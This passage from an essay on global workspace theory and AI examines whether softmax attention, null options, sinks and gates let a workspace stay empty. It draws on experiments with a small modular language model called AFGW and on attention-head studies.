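The agent that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini sketch to illustrate their conditions has no such threshold. Its competition function picks 50 items at a time, reserving ten places for the most salient perceptions and filling the other 40 with the top-ranked beliefs, desires and plans. They also describe an optional refresh function, which discards old items whose scores fall below a cut-off, such as the median score of the new items. With that cut-off, an old item with a score of 0.5 is discarded if the new median is 0.6 but kept if the median is 0.3.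 The cut-off is relative and doesn't apply to the new items, so this workspace is full whenever the modules hold enough material.

In their general description of the mind, Dehaene and Naccache write that "at any given moment" a small privileged subset of information becomes globally available, which also suggests that the workspace is usually occupied. Studies of mind blanking make it plausible that the workspace is sometimes empty, but they haven't established this.

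Even with a threshold for every candidate, the workspace might hardly ever be empty. Suppose that each weak candidate has a 5 per cent chance of igniting, independently of the others. The workspace would then be empty 86 per cent of the time with three candidates, but only 0.6 per cent of the time with a hundred. A brain with many active processes could therefore almost always have something in its workspace, even if its rule permits an empty one.

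### An unused option and a missing one

A system that never leaves its workspace empty may lack the option, or may have it and not use it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes AFGW, a small language model that can leave its workspace empty. One of its modules reads records of who holds each object, and another reads records of where each person is. Two more modules have no records. Answering "Where is the football?" requires information from both sets of records, and the modules can communicate only through the workspace.

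AFGW computes each word of its answer in four rounds. In each round, every module sends a message, and a softmax divides weight among the four messages and a NULL option, whose message is all zeros. The weighted sum then goes to all the modules and replaces the previous broadcast. The NULL option's score depends on the question and the current contents of the workspace, so the model can learn when to raise it.

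He and Wu measured the weights in the third round in four models that they had trained on fewer examples than their main models. The module with the needed information received 95.6 to 99.5 per cent of the weight on average, which left at most 4.4 per cent for NULL and the other three modules together. Removing NULL would hardly have changed how these models behaved in the third round.

The difference would appear only if every message were a poor match, so watching a system in ordinary use can't settle whether it has the option. A researcher has to make all the candidates weaker at once than they normally are. In AFGW, the researcher could ask about an object that none of the records mention and check whether the weight on NULL rises.

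He and Wu's results also suggest why the option might be useful. Some of their questions need only one module's records, so the workspace has nothing to contribute. On these questions, irrelevant broadcasts did more harm than no broadcasts. Replacing every broadcast with zeros changed the number of correct answers by at most 17 out of 512, while inserting broadcasts from unrelated inputs lowered it by between 8 and 76. But the inserted broadcasts were ordinary ones meant for other questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a faint, useless broadcast would do.

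### Full weight without full output

Premise 3 is true of softmax weights but not of what a head adds to the residual stream, because a head can output almost nothing by attending to a sink whose value vector is close to zero. Wang groups sinks, learned null scores and query-controlled gates as ways for a head to abstain.

Wang proves a result about gates on values that helps to show what softmax lacks. Suppose that two tokens each have half the weight, and that gates multiply their values by 0.1 and 0.3. The effective weights are then 0.05 and 0.15, so a total of 0.2 gets through, with 25 per cent from the first token and 75 per cent from the second. Standard softmax determines how the total is shared between the tokens but fixes the total at one. A workspace with a threshold needs something that can change the total, such as a sink, a null option or a gate.

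A learned null score, which gives heads an explicit way to abstain, improved Wang's models only slightly. It reduced prediction error by 0.0185 nats in models with 10 million parameters (about 1.8 per cent lower perplexity), by 0.0052 nats at 124 million and by 0.0103 nats at 350 million. The last figure has a standard error of 0.0084, so the true reduction could easily be close to zero. These small gains fit the view that ordinary heads already have a workable substitute for abstaining. They don't show that the substitute works equally well for every purpose, because the average error in predicting text can hide failures in rare cases.

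### Receiving weight and gaining access

The argument gets from premise 3 to the conclusion only by treating attention weight as access. For Dehaene and Naccache, a content has access when it has entered the workspace and become available for report, reasoning and flexible control, which is a fact about the whole system. But in an ordinary transformer, a token can receive 99 per cent of the weight from one query in one head and have no influence anywhere else.

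The gap is smaller in AFGW, where one softmax controls a broadcast to every module. Even there, a message can receive nearly all the weight without gaining access, because the softmax still divides its weight in the fourth round but the model answers before any module reads the result. As a control, He and Wu replaced a message in the fourth round with one from another input, and no answer changed.

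Softmax weights are also graded, whereas access is supposed to be all-or-none, but later steps can turn a graded weight into an all-or-none result. He and Wu inserted a message from another input in the third round and varied its weight. At a weight of 0.01, the message had 1 to 3 per cent of its full effect on the answers. At 0.3 it had 46 to 60 per cent, and at 0.97 it had its full effect. Each answer still named a single place rather than a blend, because the receiving modules and the output stage turned the graded input into a definite word.

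A system can also reject contents before the softmax. When a module in AFGW searches its records, it gives each one a separate match score between 0 and 1. The null share of the read is the product of one minus each score, so with two records that each score 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The module's message can then be nearly empty before the competition begins.

The argument's conclusion, that softmax alone can't grant access, is therefore true, but for a simpler reason than its premises give. Access also requires a shared workspace and modules that use its contents. These would be required even if strength didn't matter and the workspace were always full. If the conclusion instead means that no workspace can use softmax to select its contents, it is false, because a threshold can operate before or after the softmax.

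### A ballot and a blank card

A system with a null option always has a winner in one sense, because NULL wins when no content does. Whether the workspace counts as empty depends on what happens after NULL wins, as two imaginary cases show.

In the first, a club elects a chair, and the ballot includes "none of the above". That option wins, so the old chair leaves and the post stays vacant until another election, which any member can call the next day.

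In the second, a presenter on a stage must show the audience one card every minute, and one of the cards is blank. The blank card still occupies the stage, because it replaces the previous card and no other card can appear until the minute is over. The audience sees it and can react to it, perhaps by concluding that the presenter has no news.

Three tests distinguish these cases:

- **Broadcast.** Do the other modules receive something that they can tell apart from no broadcast at all?
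- **Capacity.** Does the null keep out another content for as long as it lasts?
- **Displacement.** Does the null remove what was in the workspace before?

The broadcast test matters most. If modules can recognise the null and respond to it, "nothing" has become a content. Otherwise, the null only describes a selection in which no content won. Displacement determines whether the workspace is empty afterwards, which is a separate question. If the club's rules let the old chair stay on after a vote for "none of the above", the post would still be occupied even though there was no new winner.

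| Null outcome | Broadcast | Capacity | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None of the above", with the post left vacant | No | No | Yes |
| Blank card | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-value null option in an attention head | No | It takes weight from the tokens | No, the residual stream keeps its contents |
| NULL in AFGW | Only zeros | For one round | Yes |
| Empty chunk in the Conscious Turing Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |

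AFGW falls between the two imaginary cases. If NULL takes all the weight, every module receives zeros. The zeros affect what the modules do next, because the broadcast helps determine what each one looks up in its records. But the modules also receive zeros at the start of every word, before any competition, so zeros alone don't indicate that NULL has won.

Removing a message from the workspace doesn't remove all its effects. When He and Wu took the weight that the most useful module received in the third round and gave it to NULL, their four models' correct answers fell from 333–364 out of 512 to 198–236. When they replaced the broadcasts in every round with zeros, the models answered only 116–143 correctly, so the earlier broadcasts had probably left useful traces in the modules' own memories. Dividing the weight among the other modules instead of giving it to NULL led to 168–266 correct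 answers, so here an almost empty broadcast was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than one made of less useful messages.

Wang's experiments include both kinds of null inside an attention head: a learned null score with a value fixed at zero, and an extra token at the start of the text whose value the model learns. Both can absorb weight when nothing matches, but the extra token also adds its value to the output of every query that attends to it. The difference between selecting nothing and selecting a blank item can therefore depend on whether one value vector is zero.

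Dehaene and Naccache hold that a system with flexible control has to keep track of what it knows and doesn't know. Broadcasting a recognisable null, meaning "no match found", could help by prompting other modules to search elsewhere or report ignorance. Zeros couldn't do this reliably, because they have several possible causes. But a system that broadcasts its failure no longer has an empty workspace. It has excluded every ordinary candidate but admitted a content about itself, which satisfies premise 2 only if such contents don't count.

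### Why a null option is not enough

Every attention head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a null option, but these thousands of separate heads would form one workspace only if they shared a bottleneck and other parts of the system used what passed through it. He and Wu show that even a network with a purpose-built workspace may not use it as intended.

Their main test transplants a message from one input to another. In the first input, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, it is with Bill, who is in the kitchen. The researchers run the model on the first input but insert the message that the module for holders sent on the second. They then ask where the football is. There are three informative answers:

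- "Room" means that the model ignored the transplanted message.
- "Kitchen" means that the message already contained the second input's answer and the receiving module passed it on.
- "Hospital" means that the message identified Bill and the receiving module looked up his location in its own records.

Only the last answer shows that shared information is being used as workspace theory describes. The four main AFGW models gave this kind of answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the transplant. In a variant with one sender and three receivers, all three receivers correctly combined a single transplanted message with their own records in 84 per cent of cases.

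This result depends on training as well as design, because the same competition can feed different computations. He and Wu trained two further models with the same architecture on different data. Both answered almost every question but failed when the workspace was cut off. After the transplant, however, one passed on the second input's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other combined the message with its own records in all 512.

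In another design, the broadcast had almost no effect on the answers. One module could read all the records, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. Two models of this kind answered every test question correctly. When He and Wu replaced everything the modules received from the workspace with zeros, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Inserting the broadcasts from another input changed no answers. These models had competition and broadcast, but the module that could read all the records worked out the answers by itself.

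Modules can also use a broadcast when the weights are fixed. He and Wu trained four models in which each of the four modules and NULL always received a fifth of the weight, so NULL weakened the broadcast by the same amount every time. These models answered 333 to 370 of 512 questions correctly, about as many as those with a learned competition, and their modules still combined the messages with their own records. The models lack the selective attention in Butlin and colleagues' second indicator, so they are poor candidates for a full workspace. But they show that modules can share and use information without a null option whose weight can change.

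A system that can leave its workspace empty also needs modules that can work without the workspace's contents. With the workspace zeroed, AFGW's main models correctly answered only 21 to 27 per cent of the questions that need both sets of records. The best guesses from the receiving module's own records would have been right 46 to 53 per cent of the time, so the models did worse than their remaining information allowed. He and Wu trained two other models with the workspace zeroed in half of the training examples. With the workspace switched off after training, these models lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers, but their modules could also exchange information by a second route.
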